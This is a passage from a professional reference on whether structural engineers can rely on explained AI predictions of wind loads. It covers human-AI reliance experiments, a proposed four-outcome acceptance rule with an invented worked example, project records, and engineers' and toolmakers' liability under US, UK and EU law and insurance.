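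The evidence on opacity is weaker. NCSEA's 85% wanted transparency addressed, but that doesn't mean they would refuse a tool that lacked it. In Winn's *New AI 'copilot' lets engineers guide structural designs as algorithms create them*, the structural designer Dat Ha says that engineers have been slow to adopt topology optimization, a method for deciding where a structure needs material, because it is a black box. His co-author Josephine Carstensen attributes the slow adoption to the engineer's lack of control and ownership. Both may be right, but they were describing their profession without having surveyed it.

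Some obstacles to adopting AI would remain even if engineers could explain a predicted pressure coefficient. Liability appears mainly in research on architects. Croft and Benz (2026) note in *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence* that architects questioned whether their professional indemnity insurance would cover errors caused by AI. Digital Watch's *Global survey reveals slow AI adoption across the construction industry* lists a lack of skilled staff (46%) and trouble connecting AI to existing systems (37%) as obstacles for firms. In another survey, reported by ASCE, about a fifth of infrastructure firms cited risks to their data.

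Naser suspects that habit is behind much of the reluctance, but no survey isolates its effect. A firm could distinguish the causes by asking its engineers what would persuade them to accept a particular load. An engineer who would accept it after seeing the model's errors on twenty similar buildings is worried about accuracy. One who would accept it from a wind-tunnel laboratory that took responsibility for it is worried about liability. One who would accept it only after a code committee published it may be acting from habit.

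### What reasons do to decisions

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Later experiments have mostly found something similar, with one important exception.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 members of the public whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model whose advice was correct for 75% of the cars in the pool. Half the participants also saw the model's written reasons. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested professionals on tasks from their own work. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, and 113 radiologists in the United States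 each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI score, and half also saw a heatmap marking the areas of the image that the score was based on.

| Participants | Correct advice followed, without and with reasons | Wrong advice rejected, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Public, car prices | 69.9%, 74.6% | 40.0%, 37.7% |
| Factory workers | 93.5%, 98.6% | 86.4%, 96.9% |
| Radiologists | 72.4%, 82.1% | 57.7%, 50.8% |

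All three groups followed more of the correct advice when they saw reasons for it, but only the factory workers also rejected more of the wrong advice. The car buyers rejected slightly less of it, though that difference could easily be chance. Overall accuracy still rose in every group, by about 3 percentage points for the car buyers, 7.7 for the factory workers and 4.7 for the radiologists. The last two figures use a measure that gives equal weight to faulty and faultless cases.

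The factory workers could check the heatmap against a picture of a faultless product, shown beside each product they inspected. If the heatmap marked a solder joint, they could compare the two joints in seconds. Radiologists have no picture of the same patient's chest without the lesion. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance better than explanations did. Engineers are closer to the radiologists' position, because they cannot tell by looking whether a Shapley value of −0.60 for wind angle is right.

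For loads, similar measured records are the closest equivalent to the faultless product. But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) links explanations that contain examples to more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. A checker who uses such records should therefore search for ones that contradict the prediction, rather than rely on those the supplier's software selects.

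Mishra and colleagues also tested a display that resembles a second opinion, showing some participants the AI's separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, along with the combined verdict. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the two verdicts agreed or not. Agreement still made participants more willing to follow the advice, and disagreement did not change their decisions. Across all the cars, showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

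With an AI that is right 75% of the time, those two changes together raise accuracy by about 2 points (0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1). If it were right only 40% of the time and people reacted the same way, accuracy would fall by about 1.7 points. A display that makes people more likely to agree with the AI helps them only while the model is usually right, and a load model is least likely to be right outside its training range.

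*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. It measured effects as standardised mean differences, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People who saw AI advice with explanations did better than people with no AI by 0.52, but better than people who saw the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09. If scores typically varied by 10 points, 0.09 would be less than one point. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain from adding explanations was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Explanations by input shares, by counterfactuals and by examples did not differ significantly in their effect.

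Haag's average covers only tasks with fixed answers to choose from, and it combines the benefit of accepting more correct advice with the harm of accepting more wrong advice. In structural design, the benefit does not offset the harm, because a cladding panel designed for half the suction it will face can fall into the street even if the designer got the other panels right.

### How far this applies to structural engineers

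No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations help practising structural engineers reject a wrong load. The closest studies involve trusses. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, participants designed a truss with AI suggestions whose quality could change without notice. The paper reports that designers often misjudge the AI's ability, their own, or both, and so rely on the AI at the wrong times. In *Student Reliance on Simulations*, statics students at Utah State University used a simulation to find the forces in a truss. Some had a faulty version, and the students often showed high automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's answer over other evidence. Only 34 of the 69 students who started the study finished it.

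Expertise seems to reduce over-reliance without removing it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring situations, sometimes with wrong AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong and they saw only its answer, tutors made the wrong judgment in 66% of cases and the public in 75.5%. With only written reasoning added to the answer, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compared two existing datasets and found that misleading AI lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points for non-experts on an art task and by 7 points for professionals on a dermatology task, though differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap.

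The direction of these findings probably applies to structural engineers too, because it was the same among people with very different training, but the percentages do not. Factory workers took about five seconds over each image and radiologists about eleven, whereas a designer can spend a day on a governing load, which a checker then reviews. The engineer can also add an allowance to the load, an option that isn't available to someone judging an X-ray as clear or not clear.

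*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people need to learn when to rely on the AI and when to rely on themselves. This is harder for a structural engineer than for a factory inspector. A factory can tell its inspectors the next day which defects they missed, but an engineer may retire before the design storm arrives and never find out which predicted loads were too low.

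### Remedies that researchers have tried

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that make users consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

A well-known remedy for over-reliance is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they agree with the AI. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These versions reduced over-reliance more than simply showing explanations did, but people most disliked the ones that worked best. In a design office, an engineer under pressure is likely to skip a step that feels like a waste of time. Yet showing explanations without such a step may not be enough, since *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025)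 reports that participants often spent little time on them.

For a load, the designer would write down a range before opening the prediction, such as a coefficient between −1.5 and −2.2 for a roof corner, with a sentence on what could push it higher. This takes minutes, but designers may then defend their own number. In the dermatology data, participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct one only about 10% of the time, while those whose first answer was correct kept it against wrong advice about 85% of the time. An engineer with the same habits would resist most bad predictions but also dismiss most correct warnings that the code load is too low. A prediction outside the written range should therefore prompt an investigation, but the range alone should never decide whether the prediction is accepted.

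Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that displaying a model's confidence in each prediction helped people trust it more when it was more reliable, but did not improve their decisions. Engineers can use uncertainty in a way that participants in that experiment could not, by taking the unfavourable end of a prediction interval as the load. But the interval can give false reassurance if the building is outside the range of the model's training data.

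The third idea, called evaluative AI, is to show reasons for and against a conclusion without making a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested it and found no significant improvement in decisions. The car experiment also casts doubt on the idea. When the photographs and the specifications pointed in opposite directions, some participants saw a written case for each side, but seeing the conflict did not change what people decided. Mishra and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and stating what the conflict implies about reliability.

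A checker can test the prediction without special software by writing the strongest case that the load is too low. For a tower beside a lower building, the checker might argue that the wind-tunnel records include few winds blowing straight through the gap. To make that argument, the checker has to look at the records, which they may not do if they are just reading a list of objections on a screen.

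### Younger engineers and the loss of practice

Estimating a load first works only for engineers who know how to estimate loads. The Institution of Structural Engineers is concerned that AI may deskill younger engineers, and its advice on keeping AI design tools from the most junior staff addresses that risk. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Engineering judgement in the age of AI* gives the example of an engineer who struggles to spot a subtle error in an AI's design because they have never checked a retaining wall by hand. In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, Prevatt (2026) objects that discussions of AI treat engineering as tasks to divide up and automate, and often present the change as inevitable.

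Architects share the worry. Croft and Benz report that 61% of respondents to the 2026 survey by the Royal Institute of British Architects expect AI to make it harder for people early in their careers to gain the skills they need, because it takes over routine tasks that juniors often learn from. These are opinions, and nobody has yet measured a loss of skill among structural engineers. Still, with little extra effort, a firm can have its junior engineers work out the code load and write the first estimate for every project that uses a predictor. A senior engineer can then go through the differences with them. This gives the juniors practice and provides the firm with an estimate made without sight of the prediction.

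### A rule with four outcomes

The experiments suggest reading the explanation last, because explanations tend to increase acceptance whether or not the prediction is right. The rule below is a proposal for this reference, and no institution has adopted it. Before running the model, the designer compares the building with the range of the training data. The designer then writes down an estimate and obtains a load by a separate method before opening the prediction and its explanation.

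| Outcome | Conditions | Use in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The building is in range, the explanation passes its tests, the separate load agrees or the designer can account for the difference, and the model's errors on comparable buildings are no larger than those of accepted methods | The load enters with the code's normal safety factors |
| Accept with an allowance | As above, but the errors are larger, and the supplier has measured them at comparable points | The designer adds the allowance first |
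| Use only as a comparison | The building is in range, but the designer lacks a sound explanation, a separate load, an account of the difference or a measured error | The load comes from the code or a wind-tunnel test |
| Reject | The building is out of range, or the model fails a case with a known answer | The prediction plays no part |

The designer can add an allowance for the larger prediction errors, which the code's safety factors do not cover. With or without the allowance, the minimum design pressure is still the full code pressure for the panel's own zone.

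Comparing a model's prediction with the code load is useful only if the model suits the building. If such a model predicts 30% more suction than the code, the designer should find out why before using the code load. If the model has no data on similar buildings, the designer should reject its prediction, even if it is higher than the code load, because neither agreement nor disagreement with the code is informative. A designer who still suspects that the code load is too low needs a wind-tunnel test to find out.

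The checker should apply the rule without seeing the designer's choice. If the two reach different outcomes, the more cautious one should stand until they resolve the difference.

### A plausible explanation outside the training range

Suppose a designer uses the XGBoost model from the specimen requirement to predict wind loads on a 220-metre tower that stands 15 metres from a 40-metre building. The numbers here are invented. The model was trained on wind-tunnel records of towers 80 to 160 metres high. It predicts a coefficient of −1.9 for a panel at the corner beside the gap between the buildings.

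The explanation is persuasive. SHAP starts from an average of −0.9 and assigns −0.5 to the narrow gap, −0.4 to the corner position and −0.1 to the tower's height. The designer can explain the two large shares physically, since air speeds up through a narrow gap and separates at a corner. The code gives −1.8 without the neighbour, so a slightly stronger suction makes sense. A published wind-tunnel test of a similar pair of buildings gives −2.0, which is within the specimen's 10%.

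All these points concern shorter towers. The published test used a 130-metre tower, so its agreement with the model does not support the prediction at 220 metres either. The model has no thresholds above 160 metres because its trees can split only between heights in the training data. If the checker enters 160 metres instead of 220, the prediction is still exactly −1.9 and the share for height is still −0.1. A taller tower may drive faster air from higher up down into the gap, but the model cannot show how much that matters.

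The supplier's error figures also come from towers of 160 metres or less, so they are no basis for an allowance for the 220-metre tower. Clause 2 of the specimen therefore requires the prediction to be rejected, and the cladding loads have to come from a wind-tunnel test of the two buildings.

A designer who followed the rule would have known this before running the model, by comparing 220 with 160. Reading the explanation first would have made the height limit look like a technicality, because a sensible mechanism, a code value and a published test all supported −1.9.

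The same evidence would lead to a different outcome for a 150-metre tower with close matches in the records. If the model's typical error at corner panels on towers kept out of training were 0.2, larger than a wind-tunnel test's, the designer would accept the prediction with an allowance. The one-sided 95% limit for a normal distribution would give an allowance of 1.645 × 0.2, or 0.33, changing the coefficient from −1.9 to −2.23.

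## Recording the decision and answering for it

The designer of the 150-metre tower accepted a predicted coefficient of −1.9 for the corner panel and raised it to −2.23. If the panel comes off in a storm fifteen years from now, an investigator will want to know where the −2.23 came from. By then the designer may have retired, and the supplier may have replaced the model several times.

### What goes in the file

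Clause 7 of the specimen requirement requires the project file to include the model version, the inputs, the predictions and a plan of the neighbouring buildings. Someone could repeat the prediction from these records but could not tell whether the designer had good grounds for using it. The file also needs the training range, the explanation, the test results, the separate load, and the decision with its reasons. The example record below, for the corner panel, uses invented numbers and a form that no institution has issued.

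| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Panel and use | Corner panel beside the gap, level 31; cladding pressure only |
| Tool | XGBoost pressure model, version 3.2, with the supplier's name and the date of the run |
| Inputs | Tower 150 m high; neighbour 40 m high and 15 m away; suburban terrain; all wind directions in steps of 10° |
| Training range | Towers 80–160 m, neighbours 20–80 m, gaps 10–60 m; the nearest record is a 145 m tower with a 16 m gap |
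| Estimate before the run | −1.7 to −2.3; the gap and the corner should both deepen the suction |
| Output | −1.9, with the wind blowing through the gap |
| Explanation | SHAP, starting from the average of −0.9 over all façade points in the training data: gap −0.5, corner −0.4, height −0.1 |
| Physical reasons | Air speeds up through the gap and separates at the corner |
| Tests | Signs as expected; moving the neighbour 1 m changes the output by 0.03; the gap's share stays between −0.4 and −0.6 in five retrained models |
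| Separate loads | −2.0 from a published wind-tunnel test of a 130 m tower, not in the training data; −1.8 from the code, without the neighbour |
| Error on comparable points | 0.2 at corner panels, on 24 towers kept out of training |
| Decision | Accept with an allowance of 1.645 × 0.2 = 0.33, giving −2.23 |
| Design pressure | 2.0 kPa × (−2.23 − 0.18) = −4.82 kPa; the code minimum is 2.0 × (−1.8 − 0.18) = −3.96 kPa |
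| Basis of the 2.0 kPa | Three-second gust at roof height, with Kd counted once |
| Doubts | Only six training records have towers above 140 m |
| Review if | Anyone builds closer than 15 m or makes the neighbour taller |
| Names | Designer, checker (same outcome, reached separately) and responsible engineer |

The estimate needs to be dated before the run, because nobody can prove afterwards what they expected. The row for doubts should stay, even if a cautious lawyer wants to delete it because a claimant could quote it after a failure. A later assessor needs it, and if the file contains only favourable results, readers may suspect that nobody looked for unfavourable ones.

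A façade with 2,000 panels needs only one of these records per zone, for the governing panel, with a schedule of coefficients for the others. Rejected predictions should have a short entry too. For the 220-metre tower, recording the inputs, the 160-metre limit and the word "rejected" would stop a colleague from taking −1.9 from an old spreadsheet.

Some regulators already ask for much of this. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), tells licensees to keep comprehensive records of data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and validation procedures. These records are meant to let engineers show that they were in charge of the work.

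### The seal and responsible charge

In the United States, state boards license engineers, and an engineer may seal a document only after being in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Reviewing finished documents does not count if the engineer took no part in developing them. An engineer who only approves a supplier's table of coefficients would therefore struggle to meet this definition, however carefully they read the table. An engineer who chose the inputs, checked the training range and set the acceptance rule before the run can fairly claim to have directed the work.

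NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion by its Board of Ethical Review, applies the definition to an environmental engineer who used AI for a report on a groundwater contaminant and for plans of groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles, but used an unfamiliar drafting tool for the plans and gave its output only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans.

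The ethics board considered the engineer competent and did not object to the AI tools themselves. It found that the engineer had kept direction and control of the report, but had uploaded the client's confidential information without permission and left out technical citations. It also found that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge of the plans. The board compared using AI to directing an intern: the engineer sets the guidelines and constraints, challenges the output, and accepts it only after understanding it.

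The comparison does not settle how deeply the engineer must understand the work. A senior engineer can ask an intern why the coefficient is −1.9 and have them redo the calculation. With a trained model, the engineer can only rerun it or use post-hoc explanations, and so has to find more of the evidence elsewhere.

The opinion is also inconsistent about whether the engineer had to tell the client about the AI. According to its discussion, AI shaped the documents so much that the code's rule on giving credit warranted disclosure. But it concludes that the engineer had no ethical obligation to disclose unless the contract required it, though openness is better. A firm can avoid the question by giving the client the one-page statement in clause 6 of the specimen.

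State boards matter more than ethics opinions because the boards license engineers. Their national council, NCEES, adopted a position statement in 2025, which the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors circulated in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, engineers must perform independent checks before they use an AI output. Results should be verifiable, with clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho board told its licensees that it had not adopted the statement into law or rule.

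North Carolina's board goes further: it wants licensees to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program" and to use only results they can fully understand and replicate. The guidelines rest on a binding state rule about responsible charge, but they don't define "reproducing". If the engineer must arrive at exactly −1.9 without the model, no black-box prediction could pass. If another method only has to give a load within a stated tolerance, the −2.0 from the wind-tunnel test would be enough. An engineer in North Carolina who wants to design for a predicted load should ask the board which reading it applies.

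Other American statements are broader. CLARB's *Highlights from the January 2026 ICOR Leadership Meeting* (2026) reports that ICOR, a joint body of regulators for the design professions, approved a statement that AI can support practice but cannot replace professional judgement or accountability. Missouri S&T's *Engineering certification board adopts AI and ethics policies* (2026) describes a March policy from the Council of Engineering and Scientific Specialty Boards that stresses transparency, accountability and verifiability. CLEAR, an association of regulators from many professions, wrote its AI principles for regulators and describes them as guideposts, not rules. All leave responsibility with the licensed person, but none would help much in deciding whether to accept the value of −1.9.

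### Professional duties in the United Kingdom and Europe

The United Kingdom has no general equivalent of the American seal, and professional discipline depends largely on membership of an institution. The Engineering Council's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026), published jointly with the Royal Academy of Engineering in February, added a fifth principle on responsibility for the future of technology, society and the environment. Under it, engineers are to consider fully, as far as is reasonably practicable, the risks and ethical implications of emerging technologies, of which AI is the first example listed.

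The older principles apply more directly to a predicted load. Engineers should work only within their competence, test evidence with its assumptions and uncertainty in mind, and communicate the limits of what they know. A designer who fills in the row for doubts is communicating those limits. The two bodies describe the statement as principles to help with difficult decisions, not as rules.

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Guidance on ethics* (2026) reminds members that they must also follow its Code of Conduct, which is more prescriptive. The code covers only individual members, so if a firm pushes a designer into accepting a load without a proper check, the Institution can discipline the designer and any senior members involved, but not the firm.

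Elsewhere in Europe, national law decides who may design a structure and who is responsible for it. The EU's AI Act adds little at the design stage. The tiers in the Engineers Europe note are advisory.

### Negligence and the standard of care

Someone who suffers loss from a wrong load will usually sue the engineering firm for breach of contract or negligence. In negligence, the claimant must show that the engineer owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused a loss that the law recognises. A wrong load does not by itself prove that the engineer fell below the standard. English courts ask whether a responsible body of engineers would have acted the same way, but can reject a common practice that has no logical basis. American courts generally ask what a reasonably careful engineer would have done in similar circumstances.

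An English case that did not involve AI shows that a contractor can be liable for a wrong result without having been negligent. The turbine foundations at Robin Rigg, an offshore wind farm, began to slip soon after completion. An error in an international standard's equation for capacity had made the designers overestimate the strength of the grouted connections by a factor of about ten. The trial judge found that the contractor had not been negligent, because it had followed the standard. The Supreme Court nevertheless held it liable in 2017, in *MT Højgaard v E.ON*, because a technical clause in the contract required a design that would ensure a life of 20 years.

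An engineer who relies on a load predictor is in a weaker position than that contractor. The standard had an international reputation, and competent designers used it. No comparable body of engineers yet relies on trained predictors for cladding loads, so the engineer would have to justify the decision with the evidence in the file.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement covers accidental harm under the private law of England and Wales and, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes, is not legally binding. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, report that the taskforce found the existing law of contract and negligence flexible enough not to need reform. The taskforce acknowledges a lack of precedent but does not think this makes the law uncertain.

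Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that the taskforce also finds that professionals may be liable for using AI carelessly, or for not using it where a competent colleague would have relied on it. A claim for not using AI is unlikely for loads today because few engineers use predictors, but it could become realistic if a predictor built up a good record of finding panels where the code load is too low. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they could not foresee, so an engineer who took a wind load from a chatbot should not count on sharing liability with its developer.

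CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's note on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement, lists opaque reasoning as one of three features the taskforce had in mind when it defined AI. The others are an unpredictable relation between input and output and limited control by the user. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final version adds an analysis of non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge by giving the work to somebody else. If a court found that an engineer owed the client such a duty, choosing a reputable tool with care would not be a defence.

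*The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), from the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court, describes AI liability as an area in which few cases have reached the courts. Engineers therefore have to infer from older cases, such as Robin Rigg, how a judge would treat an AI-assisted structural design. The inference is fairly safe in extreme cases. An engineer who used the −1.9 for the 220-metre tower, despite the 160-metre limit in the supplier's documents, would have great difficulty defending the decision.

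### What the tool's maker answers for

Licences for engineering software commonly state that the user must verify every result and that the maker accepts little or no liability for the design. Bean and colleagues attach a similar disclaimer to the published snow maps. Such terms often hold between a supplier and an engineering firm, subject to national limits on unfair clauses, but a third party, such as a pedestrian hit by a falling panel, has not agreed to them.

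The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets that pedestrian claim against the maker of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It defines software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, include AI systems and cloud services but exclude "information", such as the content of an e-book. The −1.9 probably counts as a result of running the software rather than as information, since the recitals recognise that software can cause damage through its execution. A supplier might argue otherwise, and the Court of Justice of the European Union may have to settle the point.

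The directive covers some losses and not others:

| Loss after a panel falls | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian's injury | Yes |
| The pedestrian's own car | Yes, unless used only for work |
| A delivery company's van | No |
| The building owner's cost of replacing sound-looking panels with the same weakness | No, if this is purely financial loss |
| The engineering firm's lost business | No |

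Only people can claim, not companies. The client and the engineer therefore still depend on their contracts and on national law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how the maker presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it, including misuse that is not unreasonable. Suppose a predictor returns −1.9 for a 220-metre tower without a warning. A claimant could argue that a safe tool would have rejected the input. The supplier would reply that its manual gives the limit and that only trained engineers use the tool. The manual may not be enough, because according to the recitals, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

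Proving what went wrong inside a model would defeat most claimants, so the law makes this easier in several steps:

1. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can have the court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits this to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.
2. The court can require the maker to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The maker may have to create new documents for this from the evidence it holds.
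3. If the maker fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The maker can try to rebut either presumption. A claimant in an AI case can show that proof is excessively difficult without having to explain the system's characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish. For a tool that predicts design loads, the disclosure rules are probably the closest EU law comes to an explainability duty, but they apply only after somebody has suffered damage and sued.

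The engineer's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the pedestrian, because Article 13 keeps the maker fully liable when a third party also contributed to the damage. Article 15 prevents the maker from limiting this liability by contract. The maker may still try to recover part of the money from the engineering firm under national law, so the record matters even if the pedestrian sues only the maker.

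The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a consultancy that trains a wind model and uses it commercially may face the same strict liability as a software company. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so if a firm downloads a researcher's free model and uses it for a façade, an injured person will normally have no product claim against the researcher.

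The directive's time limit makes it less useful for errors in load predictions. The right to compensation ordinarily expires ten years after the maker places the product on the market, however long the building stands. The design storm that ASCE 7-22 uses for ordinary buildings has only about a 1.4% chance of occurring in a given ten years (10/700). A load that is far too low could cause a failure in a weaker storm, but many errors would go unnoticed until after the right had expired. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, and a major retraining might qualify. The limit is 25 years for injuries that take years to appear.

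The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May moved forward by one day. Older tools stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Each member state must also pass its own law, because a directive alone does not create obligations between private parties. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had passed their laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

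In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing back separate liability rules for AI.

The United Kingdom may follow the directive's approach to software. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes a Law Commission consultation, open until 14 January 2027, on bringing software and AI under strict product liability. The commission expects to report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate. On its *Product liability* page, the commission proposes to keep the existing defences, updated for digital products, and to extend the final time limit to 25 years for harm that stays hidden.

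### Insurance and contract terms

Professional indemnity insurance, called professional liability or errors-and-omissions cover in the United States, pays claims arising from a firm's negligent professional work. The RIBA survey found that architects doubt whether it would cover errors caused by AI, and some insurers have written exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover injury and property damage but usually exclude professional services. The term "generative AI" usually includes chatbots but not XGBoost models.

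The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion that is of more concern to engineers. It is meant for errors-and-omissions policies, among others, and bars cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. A firm with such a clause could lose its cover for a façade failure because one coefficient came from an AI predictor, even if an unrelated mistake caused the failure. It is unclear how widely insurers of structural engineers have adopted similar wording.

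A firm should therefore describe its use of a predictor to its insurer before the first project and ask for a written reply. In the United Kingdom, business customers must disclose every material circumstance when they buy or renew a policy, and an insurer could well regard AI-predicted cladding loads as material. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets people harmed by an AI system sue the liability insurer directly, with a rebuttable presumption of causation. This gives insurers another reason to ask about AI use.

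In its contract with the client, the firm should promise reasonable skill and care, not that the façade will be fit for its purpose. After Robin Rigg, a designer can be liable under the stricter promise without being negligent, and indemnity policies often exclude liability that a firm takes on only by contract. The contract should also specify the fallback and who pays for the wind-tunnel test.

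The firm needs terms from the supplier that the standard licence may lack. The supplier should keep old model versions available, report errors it later discovers in the data, and hand over the information the firm would need to defend a claim. Reed Smith advises businesses to secure such access to information in their supply contracts. Any cap on the supplier's liability also matters. If a licence limits it to a year's fee of €10,000 and recladding costs €2 million, the firm and its insurer carry 99.5% of the risk.

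### What an explanation does to responsibility

Engineers disagree about how much an explanation should count when someone has to answer for a load. Some think engineers may sign only what they understand, so nobody can sign off on an unexplained load. Others think verification is enough, as it already is for wind-tunnel pressures. Still others suspect that explanations mostly shift blame onto engineers who have no real control over the tool.

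Two hypothetical failures help show how the views differ. In both, a corner panel on a 150-metre tower tears off in a storm and injures someone on the pavement.

In the first failure, the explanation contained a warning sign. The model predicted −1.2 where the code gives −1.8, and SHAP attributed +0.3 to the narrow gap, meaning the gap reduced suction. Air normally speeds up through a narrow gap, which increases suction. The designer wrote "shelter from the neighbour" in the file and used −1.2. Nearly all the narrow gaps in the training data later turned out to be on sites sheltered by other tall buildings.

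In the second failure, the model predicted −1.9, the shares agreed with mechanics, and the explanation passed every test. A published wind-tunnel test gave −2.0, and the designer used −2.23. The true coefficient was about −2.8. The tubes connecting the pressure taps to the sensors had damped the sharpest peaks by about 30%, and the published test came from the same laboratory and used the same tubes.

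The demand for understanding would have stopped the first load only if someone had enforced it. The designer thought they understood the +0.3, and an engineer with a deadline can easily settle on "shelter" as the reason. The North Carolina board's test of independent reproduction is stricter, because no method without the model would have produced −1.2. In the second failure, the designer understood the prediction as well as anyone could, and the load was still wrong. Applied strictly, the rule would also exclude an opaque model that correctly predicted a load above the code's, a drawback that neither failure shows.

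Verification works well against the first failure. The code value alone showed that the prediction was either a third too low or needed a very good justification, and using the full code pressure as a minimum would have kept the panel at −1.8. The explanation did harm because it gave the designer an excuse for the difference. But once the +0.3 was in the file, the designer could not treat it as irrelevant. A claimant's expert would ask why a competent engineer saw the wrong sign and did not investigate.

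The second failure is a harder case for those who rely on verification, because the designer did verify the prediction, but against a source with the same fault. Their comparison with wind tunnels is also weaker than it seems. A laboratory hired for the project signs its report and is accountable to the client for it, whereas the supplier of a predictor usually disclaims responsibility for the result. An engineer who treats a prediction like a laboratory report therefore takes on responsibility that the laboratory would have shared.

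The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The term does not fit the designer in the first failure, who had the code value and the odd sign and could have rejected the load. It would fit better if the firm had allowed only an hour to review forty panels. It fits the second designer well, because only the laboratory, or a supplier that examined its records, could have discovered the damped peaks. Yet the engineer's name is on the drawings, and a neat list of physical reasons in the file may look like a personal endorsement of the model.

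The new directive eases this problem for injured people. A pedestrian injured in the EU by either failure could claim the whole loss from the toolmaker, if the tool was defective and the claim was made in time. The building owner could not, and would probably claim against the engineer instead. NSPE has proposed in a position statement that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If boards adopted that for load predictors, a named person at the supplier would be responsible for the training data.

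Until then, verification should decide whether a load enters the design, because it is the only one of the three that tests the load itself. The engineer still has to understand enough mechanics to recognise a share with the wrong sign, and an unexplained warning should block the load even when the numbers agree. Whoever could have found an error should answer for it, so the supplier's contract has to cover faults in the data. The specimen record also needs one more row naming the laboratories that produced the training data and the separate load, which would have shown that the same laboratory produced both in the second failure.
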